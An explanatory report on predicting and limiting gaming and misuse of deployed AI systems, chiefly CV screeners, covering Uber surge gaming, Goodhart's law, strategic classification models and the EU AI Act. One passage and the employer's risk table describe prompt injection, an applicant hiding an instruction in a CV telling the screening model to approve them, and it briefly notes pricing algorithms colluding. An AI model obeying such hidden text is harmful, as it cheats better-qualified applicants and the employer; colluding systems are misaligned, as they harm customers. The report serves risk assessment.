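# Gaming, distorted incentives and misuse of deployed AI systems: how to predict, rate and limit them

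## Effects that appear only after people respond

Organisations now use artificial intelligence to screen job applications, draft hospital records, set prices and answer questions from the public. Before launch, developers mostly test a system's output, such as whether it picks good candidates or writes accurate notes. These tests don't show second-order effects, which are consequences that arise because people change their behaviour in response to a system, and not from its output alone. For example, a job applicant who learns that software reads the CVs first will write a different CV.

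Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *CIRCLE*, a framework for evaluating AI in real use. They separate a model's "primary effects", which are its immediate outputs, from the "secondary effects" that follow in everyday life, such as changes to workflows, job roles and decisions. They argue that most evaluation covers only the outputs.

### Errors, second-order effects and misuse

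A deployed system can also do harm without anyone adapting to it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, recall that Amazon built a CV screener that systematically disadvantaged women. The harm came from an error in the system rather than from anything applicants did, and Amazon found the error by testing.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose surroundings adapt to them, describes pilots who rely heavily on the autopilot and can lose some of their flying skill. This second-order effect causes trouble when the pilot has to take over, even if the autopilot works perfectly throughout.

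Misuse is the use of a system for a harmful purpose, or in a harmful way, that its provider did not intend. The provider is the organisation that builds the system or offers it to others. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of text generators, which make it possible to mass-produce spam pages that clog search results.

An assessor needs to know whether a problem is an error, a second-order effect or misuse, because each calls for a different test. An employer can look for errors by running a screener on old applications, provided someone knows which of those applicants turned out well. Old applications are little help with second-order effects, because the applicants were writing for a human reader. More generally, Dean and colleagues point out that training a model on a fixed set of data takes no account of how the system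 will change the setting it works in. A test can show that misuse is possible, but how much occurs depends on who wants to misuse the system and what they would have to spend or risk to do it.

### Who responds, and what they can change

The people whose applications, claims or work an AI system scores or sorts have the most obvious reason to respond. They control much of the material the system uses, and they can reword it, withhold it, or change when they take part.

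Uber's software added a surge fee to the fare whenever too few drivers were online for the number of customers. Some drivers organised mass log-offs so that the software would register a shortage and raise the price, according to the University of Warwick's *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse* (2017). The finding came from three researchers who interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 blogs on a drivers' website. One driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge," while another warned that Uber would find out.

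In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence of this in prices. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, the surge fee jumped repeatedly in the evenings, and the passenger capacity of arriving flights did not explain the jumps. They also modelled the incentive for two drivers competing for a given number of customers. Round figures for illustration would be an average of 1.5 customers at a time, a base fare of $10 and a maximum surge fee of $10.

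| What the two drivers do | Fare | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $10 | $7.50 each |
| One logs off | $13.33 | $13.33 for the driver online, $6.67 for the other |
| Both log off, then return together | $20 | $15 each |

The result in the last row depends on the drivers coming back online and accepting a customer before the software lowers the price. With these figures, two drivers who log off together double their earnings, but a driver who logs off alone loses money, which is presumably why the drivers needed a website to organise on. When there are few customers and the surge fee is also low, each driver in the model earns more by staying online whatever the other does, so the scheme fails.

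Uber responded by capping the surge fee at the airport, but the evening surges continued at the capped amount. Cofone and Strandburg note that it also closed some of the loopholes drivers had found and kept updating the system. Schröder and colleagues found similar price patterns in several other cities among the 137 locations they examined, though whether drivers caused them cannot be proved from prices alone. Drivers have not clearly benefited since then. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in the UK, before and after Uber introduced a later scheme also called dynamic pricing. Afterwards, pay was lower, Uber's share was larger, and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs.

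Operators, the organisations or staff that use an AI system in their work, also respond to it. They can change how carefully they check the output, who checks it and what goes into the records. Schwartz and colleagues use the example of a school, where the worry is that teachers will hand over their own judgement to a classroom chatbot. Hospitals that bill differently once software drafts their notes are another example.

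Operators usually choose the measure as well, and they may choose one that suits them. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives university grades as an example. In one study of 200 American institutions, A grades rose from 15 percent of all letter grades in 1960 to 43 percent in 2009. Students like high grades, instructors who give them get better reviews, and satisfied graduates may donate to the university. None of these groups has much reason to object, so an assessor who only watches students for cheating will miss the grade inflation.

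Outside users use AI for their own ends, and other people have to deal with the results. They neither run the system nor are judged by it. The main thing they can change is how much material those other people have to handle, as with the search spam and the floods of AI-written bug reports sent to software projects.

Software systems can also respond to each other. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* notes that pricing algorithms that learn while competing with each other can end up colluding, even though none was built to. An assessor usually only needs to ask who runs the other system and what they gain from it.

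### Proxies, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Much of this behaviour depends on proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the thing one cares about. Uber cared about whether enough drivers were available, and it counted those who were logged in. An employer cares about how well someone would do the job, but nobody can observe that in advance, so it scores the CV.

In the mid-1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about measures of the money supply, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control things. Hood and Piotrowska give his original wording in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*. The popular version comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."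 The standard illustration is a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, in which a nail factory meets a production target set in tons by making one gigantic nail.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, comes from the study of social programmes in the same decade. It holds that the more a number counts in decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. The distortion of the activity itself goes beyond Goodhart's law. In an experiment in Texarkana, in the southern United States, contractors earned money according to how far their pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test. The scores became a poor measure of what pupils had learned, and the teaching also got worse. The worse teaching is an example of incentive distortion, a change in incentives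 that draws people away from the purpose the system serves.

Neither law comes with a number. They give a reason to expect pressure on a proxy and no idea of how far or how fast it will give way, and some proxies hold up well. Cofone and Strandburg argue that serious gaming usually needs a weak proxy, because a faithful one tends to have a causal link to the thing it stands for. Even a poor proxy can be safe if people cannot alter it; nobody can change their age. They set four conditions that must all hold before publishing details of a system makes gaming seriously worse:

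- the proxy is loose enough to leave some room;
- the details concern something people are able to change;
- the change is worth its cost to them;
- it raises the score without raising, or better reflecting, their true eligibility.

An organisation that keeps its criteria secret "to prevent gaming" should be able to show all four. Secrecy can also hide a bad measure.

### Gaming, improvement and the quarrel over the line

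Gaming means changing what a system measures to get a better result without improving what the measure stands for. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of research on people who adapt to algorithms, gives one example of gaming and one of real improvement. A borrower who opens more credit card accounts to raise a credit score is no more likely to repay. A pupil who studies harder to pass an admissions threshold is also responding to an incentive, but the school should welcome this because studying makes the pupil a better candidate.

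Many cases are less clear. Suppose an applicant ran a warehouse for six years under the title "shift lead", and changes the CV to "warehouse manager" because the software searches for that phrase. The change raises the applicant's score without making them better at the job, so it meets the definition of gaming. But it is hard to see what the applicant did wrong, since the old score was too low.

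Laufer and colleagues extend the point by imagining a law firm that favours candidates who play golf, because golf is associated with a privileged background. A strong law graduate who has never played takes lessons, talks about golf at the interview and gets the job. She has beaten the firm's test, and as a result the firm has hired a good lawyer. A second candidate has a weak record but grew up playing golf, and passes by networking over it, which benefits the firm but not society. A third has a weak record, does not play, and passes by lying. An assessor who looks only for people who learned or faked something to fit the test will flag the good lawyer and the liar, but may miss the weak candidate who already played golf.

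The disagreement over what counts as gaming is partly about whose purpose the measure should serve. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming so that avoiding an unjustified refusal does not count. Hood and Piotrowska instead treat gaming as something like tax avoidance, which goes against the spirit of a rule but stops short of outright fabrication, and they expect people to disagree about which acts qualify.

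The sociologist Malte Ziewitz found the same uncertainty among British consultants who help websites rank higher in search engines. Kozlowska (2021) summarises his study in *Rethinking Gaming*, starting with the American retailer J.C. Penney. In 2011 the New York Times reported that links from a mass of irrelevant pages had raised the company's site in Google's results, and Google pushed it back down. Few would defend using links that way, but Kozlowska asks whether trading links is acceptable where paying for them is not, and whether a struggling small business deserves the same treatment as a big retailer.

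In practice, it seems best to use "gaming" only as a description and to ask separately whether the response does harm. If many people game a measure for good reasons, the easiest remedy may be to improve the measure. Punishing people for taking golf lessons would not improve the law firm's test.

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI model reads to change what the model does. For example, a job candidate might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve them. Researchers have looked for this trick in real applications, according to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*. Prompt injection works because a language model has no built-in boundary between its instructions and the text it is meant to assess. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025)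 writes that there may never be a complete fix.

### An invented employer

An employer might receive 10,000 applications a year and have time for 500 interviews. An AI model scores every application against the job description, and recruiters invite the 500 highest-scoring applicants. Because the number of interviews is fixed, anyone who moves into the top 500 pushes someone else out.

All three groups can respond. Applicants can reword or exaggerate their CVs, or hide instructions for the model in them. Recruiters can stop reading anything below the cut-off, and after a year or two they may no longer notice when the ranking is poor. Outsiders can sell CV-tuning services, much as the search consultants sell theirs. A manager might also misuse the model by asking it to guess which applicants are pregnant.

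The employer wants to know about these things before launch, while the design is still cheap to change. The assessment runs in this order:

1. List the ways in which applicants, recruiters and outsiders could respond, including the unlikely ones.
2. Work out the gains: who would profit from each response, by how much, and at what cost to themselves.
3. Compare the list with evidence of what people did when other organisations introduced similar systems.
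4. Rate each response for likelihood, meaning how probable or frequent it is over a stated period, and for severity, meaning how much harm it does when it happens, counting how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.
5. Mitigate the responses that rate worst, whether by changing the measure, limiting what people can submit, restricting access or looking for abuse.
6. Check the forecast against what people actually do after launch, and correct it.

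## Listing possible gaming and misuse before launch

A recruiter, a hiring manager, someone who knows the software and, ideally, a recent job applicant can draw up the employer's list together in an afternoon by working through five steps.

1. Name every group that touches the system, including people who never log in to it.
2. Write down what each group wants.
3. Write down what each group can change, such as the text it submits, how often it submits, the settings, or how carefully it reads the results.
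4. Ask what the system makes cheaper, and for whom.
5. Write each possible effect as one sentence: who does what, and whom it harms.

It is easy to leave out groups when listing who a system could affect. For a hiring system, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, a method for generating examples of harm, listed the applicant and the hiring manager, but also other applicants, future applicants, the applicant's family and friends, the HR team, the system's developers and several demographic groups. The system could hurt all of these people. The employer also needs to consider people who could exploit it, such as firms that sell CV advice.

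Asking which tasks will take less time or money reveals effects that people miss when they ask only what each group wants. A prejudiced manager could always have searched CVs for signs that an applicant was pregnant, but searching 10,000 CVs would have taken weeks, whereas with a language model it takes one request. Managers may also see less reason to pay recruiters once it costs almost nothing to read an application.

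Describing each effect in a single sentence forces people to be specific. "Applicants may game the system" is too vague to rate or check later. If nobody can say whom an effect harms, it may not belong on the list. For example, an experienced shift lead writing "warehouse manager" on a CV probably doesn't.

For the invented employer, a first list might look like this.

| Who acts | What is now cheap | Entry |
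|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Matching a CV to an advert | Applicants paste phrases from the advert into their CVs without the experience to back them up, and take interviews from people who described real experience in their own words. |
| Applicants | Addressing the model directly | An applicant hides an instruction to the model in a CV, and a better-qualified person loses the interview. |
| Recruiters | Skipping applications | Recruiters stop reading anything ranked below 500th, and good applicants whom the model underrates lose their chance of a second look. |
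| Recruiters | Re-running the ranking | A recruiter rewords the job description until a friend reaches the top 500, and the applicant in 500th place drops out. |
| Managers | Searching every CV for private facts | A manager asks the model which applicants seem to be pregnant and rejects them. |
| Managers | Screening with fewer staff | Managers halve the recruiting team, and applicants suffer because nobody has time to correct the model. |
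| Outsiders | Testing what scores well | A CV-advice firm sends in hundreds of fake applications to learn which phrases work, and applicants who can't afford its advice fall behind. |

Entries that sound unlikely stay on the list until the group comes to rate them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, part of this work will become a legal duty. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems ...". The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider that advertises its screener as a way to spot who will stay in the job for years would therefore struggle to call that use misuse.

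The manager who looks for pregnant applicants fits the definition well, and so do recruiters who let the ranking decide even though the instructions tell them to check it. Gaming by applicants fits less clearly, because applicants write text for the system but don't operate it. Recital 65 of the EU AI Act, in the law's explanatory introduction, is broader. It includes risks that arise from the interaction between a system and its environment, which seems to cover people who adapt to the system.

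The EU AI Act's *Article 9* sets out what the provider of a high-risk system has to do:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that come to light in data gathered after launch;
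- adopt measures against the risks.

Read literally, Article 9 requires measures only against the risks identified in intended use, so a provider could evaluate misuse and then do nothing about it. Recital 65, however, calls for measures that take account of misuse as well. The duty also leaves out some of the employer's concerns. Gaming that merely fills the interviews with mediocre candidates is a problem for the employer, but it doesn't obviously threaten anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through the system's design or by supplying adequate technical information.

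These duties don't apply to hiring systems yet. According to the National Law Review, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. If an employer launches a screener now, the screener's provider therefore has about a year to put this process in place.

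### Forms, and the people who fill them in

Microsoft has a Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template for pre-launch reviews and a separate exercise called Harm Modeling. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) used Harm Modeling in an experiment. Harm Modeling has four steps: define the technology's purpose, describe its uses, consider the stakeholders, and assess the potential for harm. The stakeholders include people who are not customers, and the exercise covers what each group values, how it should benefit and how the technology could harm it.

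This overlaps with the first two steps of the employer's procedure, and the question about benefits is a useful addition. But these questions are about what the technology does to people, so someone could answer them all carefully and never think of the CV-advice firm. The employer therefore also has to ask what people can change and what has become easier to do.

A good form doesn't help much if staff ignore it. In *I Don't Think RAI [responsible AI] Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Its data scientists largely ignored the assessment templates, and one team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

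Nahar and colleagues then had a language model write short stories about surprising and severe harm related to each person's work. In one, maintenance software puts off repairs to a building's accessibility lift because hardly anyone uses it, and a disabled employee is trapped for hours. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times more time identifying harms than those who read ordinary ones, and named five times as many new categories of harm. The employer could try this by opening its meeting with the story of one rejected applicant.

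### Language models that suggest harms

Several research groups have built tools that suggest possible harms. In AHA!, the user describes a system, and the software builds a grid that pairs each group of affected people with each type of error. One square might represent applicants whom the system wrongly rejects. For each square, the software writes the start of a short story ("you may be harmed because…"), and crowd workers and a language model complete it.

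Buçinca and colleagues tested this on five imagined systems, one of them for hiring, with 98 crowd workers and the model GPT-3. They collected 4,113 examples and judged only 7 percent to be nonsense or not a harm. In the hiring case, the crowd produced about 11 kinds of harm for each affected group, GPT-3 about as many, and the two together nearly 14, which is a reason to use both people and a model. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed, though some warned that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them.

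AHA! can miss some gaming because its stories begin with an error by the system. People can game a screener even when it scores every CV exactly as designed. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) develops a similar method and also applies it to hiring. Its stories begin with biases, such as training data that underrepresents a group, so it can miss the same cases.

Farsight works inside the software that developers use to write prompts. It shows news reports of related incidents, and a language model suggests uses, the people affected and possible harms. Wang and colleagues tested it on 42 people at Google. They randomly assigned 14 people each to Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined Harm Modeling with a list of harm types. Each person listed harms from an email summariser without help, practised on a different system with their assigned aid, then listed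 harms from an article summariser without help.

| Aid | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | 2.42 more |
| Simpler Farsight | 3.00 more |
| Written guide | 0.14 fewer |

Seven raters then scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and none of the aids significantly changed their scores. But the raters barely agreed with each other, so a change in the quality of the harms could easily have gone undetected. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

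The change in people's thinking may be the more useful finding for the employer. At first, most participants started from ways the software could fail. After using any of the aids, more of them started from who would use it and for what. Both versions of Farsight also led more people to consider deliberate misuse. One participant said that going from uses to people to harms was better than "bouncing around".

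*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) starts from real events instead. It describes a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 past AI incidents and picks out the most relevant ones. GPT-4o rated the tool's choices above those of a simple text search in 86 percent of comparisons, and in 85 percent for products from the twenty months after the training data ended. The tool had also learned from ratings by GPT-4o, which probably raised its scores. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 43 of 50 comparisons, so GPT-4o's ratings were not arbitrary. However, Tang and colleagues tested whether an incident looked relevant to a product, not whether a similar one later happened there.

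### Has anyone checked the forecasts?

Nobody seems to have measured how accurate these methods are. That would mean taking a list of predicted harms for a particular system, waiting a year or two, and checking which occurred and which harms the list missed. The studies above measured how many harms people named, how varied those harms were, or how plausible someone found them.

The closest thing to such a test uses company filings. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that matter to the business. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents. The company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident in 45 percent of cases, only afterwards in 5 percent, and never in the remaining half.

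The criteria for a match were loose, since a general warning about AI errors could count. A company that lists many risks will also match some incidents by luck, so a long, vague list can look like foresight. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of harm at random among each company's incidents, the filings still matched 54 percent of system failures, compared with 62 percent without shuffling.

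Companies never disclosed the risk type in 42 percent of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, most of which involved a user or third party misusing the system. Companies that only used someone else's AI had disclosed the risk beforehand in 24 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for companies that provided the system. These figures can't show what the companies foresaw, because a company may know about a harm but leave it out if it would cost investors nothing.

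*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared expert opinion with incidents more directly. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a ranking of the main security risks in applications built on language models. About 29 practitioners had scored the candidate risks, and Lambros and Wilson built a second ranking from 6,639 incidents. Agreement between the practitioners' scores and the incident ranking was about 0.20, on a scale like the one for Farsight's raters, and the margin of error included zero.

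The experts may not be to blame, because language models sorted the incidents into categories, with accuracy ranging from 93 percent for some categories to 13 percent for another. The experts were also ranking importance, not predicting how often something would happen. For now, the employer should treat its list as a set of things to watch for, and date it so that someone can compare it with later events.

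### What providers learn from banned accounts

Providers of general-purpose models publish reports on accounts they have banned. These reports describe how people have tried to misuse the models, including ways a planning group would be unlikely to imagine.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. Fake posts are an obvious misuse to list for a text generator, but the same accounts also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and used it to extract usernames, tidy links for worksheets and polish their work reports. In August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

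An assessor can use such a report by writing each case in the same form as the list (who does what, and whom it harms) and then asking who might do something similar in the setting being assessed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of scammers who posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both prompts typed into ChatGPT and an automated chatbot. A fraudster could similarly pose as the employer, interview hundreds of applicants by chatbot and charge each of them a fee, so the employer can add this as an eighth entry. Applicants who already expect software to handle their applications may find the impersonation convincing.

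The reports cover only what a provider caught and chose to publish. People who escaped detection may work quite differently from those who were caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that these groups combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages, so one provider may see only part of an operation. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer may not show up in any provider's records. A rise in bans does not show that misuse is growing, since the provider may have gained users or improved its detection.

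Some harms are also never recorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives self-harm linked to chatbots as an example of something too private or diffuse for individual reports to capture, and recommends surveys and data from providers instead. The employer could run a small anonymous survey asking recent applicants how they prepared their CVs and whether anyone had offered to get them past the software.

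## Working out who gains from gaming

The employer now has a list of possible responses and needs to know which would pay off, and for whom. Researchers usually approach this with a model known as strategic classification, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out in *Strategic Classification* as a game with two moves. First, the decision-maker announces a rule, f, for accepting or rejecting people. Then each person, who starts with features x (the contents of a CV, for example), may change them to x' at a cost c(x, x'). They choose the x' that gives the largest value of

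f(x') − c(x, x')

where f(x') is what the resulting decision is worth to them.

People change something only if they would otherwise fail and passing is worth more to them than the effort or money it takes. They then spend as little as they can to pass. Knowing this, the decision-maker looks for the rule that accepts the people it would have chosen if nobody had changed anything. Most later research keeps this set-up, according to *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025).

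Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents could respond by buying an attic full of unread books. Their model treats every change as gaming and leaves out real improvement.

### A worked example

Suppose a screener scores CVs out of 100, and an honest score of 70 or more means the applicant is qualified. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. An interview is worth $100 to an applicant, and each faked point costs $5, in time or in fees to a CV adviser.

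An applicant with an honest score of 60 needs ten more points, pays $50 for them and gains $50 overall. An applicant with an honest score of 50 needs 20 points, which cost $100, and breaks even. If people who break even also buy the points, everyone with an honest score of 50 or more passes.

The employer could raise the pass mark to 90. Applicants who score 70 can just afford to fake the 20 points they now need, and applicants who score 69 can't afford to fake 21, so the employer gets its original selection back. But a qualified applicant who scores 80 now has to spend $50 faking 10 points to get an interview they used to get with an honest CV.

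Alternatively, the employer could leave the mark at 70 and try to catch people who fake. Suppose it catches half of them, and those caught lose the interview and a further $50. Faking then brings in $25 on average (half of $100, minus half of $50), before the cost of faking. That covers the cost of faking five points, so only people whose real score is 65 or more still gain.

| Policy | Who passes | Cost to a qualified applicant on 80 |
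|---|---|---|
| Mark of 70, no checks | Everyone from 50 up | $0 |
| Mark of 90, no checks | Everyone from 70 up | $50 |
| Mark of 70, half of fakers caught | Everyone from 70 up, and half of those from 65 to 69 | $0 |

Checks look better than a higher mark here, but the example assumes no false accusations. If 2 percent of honest applicants were wrongly accused, the average loss across all honest applicants would be $3.

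The result also depends heavily on the cost of faking. If a chatbot cut that cost to $1 a point, an interview would be worth 100 faked points, and no pass mark on a 100-point scale would keep anyone out. Catching half of the fakers would still stop everyone below 45.

The invented employer differs from this example because it interviews the top 500 applicants instead of setting a fixed pass mark, so the cut-off depends on what everyone submits. If the 500th-best applicant has an honest score of 70, the cut-off will climb to 90 without anyone deciding to raise it, because at any lower cut-off more than 500 people could gain by faking their way past. The same 500 people get interviews as if nobody had faked, but those with honest scores below 90 had to fake to get them. An employer that only checks whether its interviewees are good would not notice the problem.

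### What a higher mark costs honest applicants

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost the "social burden", meaning the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. In the example, it is zero at a mark of 70. At a mark of 90 it is about $33, if qualified applicants' honest scores are spread evenly from 70 to 100.

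They proved that, for a broad class of costs, a decision-maker facing gaming can't become more accurate by raising its threshold without also raising the burden, but it can choose how far to raise the threshold. At a mark of 80, everyone from 60 up passes, and the burden is about $8. If applicants' scores are evenly spread, raising the threshold halfway therefore removes half of the unqualified people for a quarter of the burden.

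Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice will often lie in between. For example, after a natural disaster an aid agency has to limit false claims, but the people who most need help may find it very hard to change anything in their applications. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a system. Self-published romance authors, for instance, swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

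Institutions left to themselves may not settle on moderately strict standards. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and borrowers who keep adapting to each other. The lenders tended to become strict, which placed a burden on good borrowers, who had to meet their demands. Better detection of faking reduced this burden, and telling rejected borrowers how to improve encouraged real improvement. Retraining the software faster could make things worse by leaving the lenders with mostly unqualified borrowers who gamed it.

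### When gaming costs some people more

Some applicants can pay for advice or have a friend in the industry, while others write their CVs after a night shift. Suppose each point gained by faking costs the first group $5 and the second group $10.

| Pass mark | Who passes at $5 a point | Who passes at $10 a point |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Everyone from 50 up | Everyone from 60 up |
| 80 | Everyone from 60 up | Everyone from 70 up |
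| 90 | Everyone from 70 up | Everyone from 80 up |

With a mark of 80, the employer interviews unqualified people from the first group, and with a mark of 90 it turns away qualified people from the second. Any mark in between produces both mistakes. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found the same pattern in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), using a more general model where the decision-maker has to apply one rule to both groups. One of their examples is the SAT, an American college admissions test, for which some families can afford preparation courses and repeat attempts.

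Hu and colleagues found that helping the second group, perhaps with free CV advice, can leave both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the employer chose a mark of 80 because it would rather interview a few weak applicants than lose good ones. Free advice then cuts the second group's cost to $5 a point. The employer raises the mark to 90, because it can now do so without losing anyone qualified. A second-group applicant who starts at 75 used to pay $50 to reach 80 and now pays $75 to reach 90. One who starts at 85 used to pay nothing and now pays $25. Applicants in the first group also pay more or lose their interviews. Only the employer gains, provided the advice was cheap to supply.

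Raising the pass mark can also widen the gap between groups even when faking is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language. Qualified non-native speakers therefore start with lower scores and have to raise them more to pass.

Milli and colleagues found a similar difference in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the threshold for a loan would widen the gap between the two groups in what creditworthy people would have to spend to qualify. The difference in scores comes from real data, but they assumed the cost of raising a score.

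### Whether to keep the rule secret

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows the rule, but Podimata notes that people seldom know all of it in practice. An employer might hope to prevent gaming by keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, as the CV-advice firm on the employer's list would be doing. But they accept that some systems may turn out to need secrecy.

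In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, an earlier McGill Law Journal article, Cofone and Strandburg group their conditions for harmful gaming under three questions: how closely the proxy is tied to the real aim, how easily people can alter the proxy, and whether altering it leads to a worse decision.

A software company might screen applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. Subscribing is cheap and only loosely linked to programming skill, so the company would end up hiring people who had merely subscribed. If it used grades in software engineering courses instead, it could check them with the university, and applicants would have to learn the subject to raise them. The company would then have good reason to publish its rule.

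Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is possible in fewer cases than advocates of secrecy say. People have no control over what the software is trying to predict. Much of the data comes from third parties, such as banks, and is hard to falsify. When a formula combines many features, someone may have to change several together to get a better result. They therefore think organisations can often publish the features they use and keep the weights secret. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) similarly separates cases where people can respond to a rule, such as tax compliance and benefit eligibility, from cases where they can't, such as past convictions and medical diagnoses.

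This is convincing for a lender that works from bank records, but less so for the hypothetical employer, whose applicants write their own CVs. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that people can easily falsify CVs, but expect decision-makers to rely mainly on verified information. An employer might check the claims of 500 interviewees, but is unlikely to check those of 10,000 applicants before choosing whom to interview.

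Complexity is also less of an obstacle to gaming than it was. An applicant can ask a similar language model to score ten versions of a CV and send the best one without understanding the formula. Cofone and Strandburg set aside systems that learn from raw, unlabelled data because organisations rarely used them to make decisions about individuals. A language model that reads whole CVs is close to that kind of system, and it has no clear list of features to publish.

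Large-scale gaming has also happened outside hiring. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a poverty index used to decide who could receive welfare. Within a decade, the most common score had moved past the threshold, and almost the whole population qualified. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether households or officials had altered the answers. Still, Cofone and Strandburg may be right that most systems are hard to game, and CV screening may be an exception.

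Keeping a decision rule secret can backfire, even where gaming is easy. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who judges people one at a time and can change the rule along the way. In one version, everyone sees the current rule. In another, people know only the past rules, as college applicants might know earlier years' cut-off scores, and respond to an average of them.

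Hiding the current rule multiplied the number of mistakes the decision-maker could make in the worst case. In some settings, the multiplier depends on how much weight people give older rules. If each rule counts for 90 percent as much as the one that came after it, the multiplier is roughly ten. In other settings, it depends on how many different starting profiles people can make look the same.

This is partly because people who can see they have no chance leave their features alone, so the decision-maker learns what rejected applicants are really like. People who are guessing at the rule may change their features anyway. But these are worst-case results for a rule that may keep changing, so they don't show that an employer with one stable, unpublished rule would do better by publishing it.

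An employer could also publish part of its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at both have little to do, while those who know only one must learn the other or risk failing. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people are cautious and change their features only if the change would get them accepted under every rule the decision-maker might be using. In their model, outcomes depended on the amount of ambiguity and were usually best somewhere between full disclosure and none.

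Keeping the pass mark vague achieves little on its own. Suppose the real mark is 70, but the employer says only that it is between 70 and 80. Cautious applicants aim for 80. Everyone from 60 up passes, and qualified applicants who would score 70 to 79 honestly game the test unnecessarily to be safe, just as if the employer had announced a mark of 80.

### How people depart from the model

Few people are as good at this as the model assumes. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people in the United States to help an imaginary relative apply to college. Each participant saw a bar chart of how much weight an AI system gave to features such as the CV and the cover letter, then divided ten hours of preparation among the features. Each extra hour on the same feature brought a smaller gain, so finding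 the best plan took some arithmetic.

| What the participant saw | Who found the best plan |
|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 21 of 27 |
| Four features, similar weights | 14 of 25 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 5 of 24 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 1 of 24 |

In the hardest version, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview and none on the LinkedIn profile. On average, participants spent about four hours too few on the interview, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the profile. Real applicants might try harder, since the survey took only five or six minutes and no college place depended on it, but they rarely get a complete and accurate chart of the weights.

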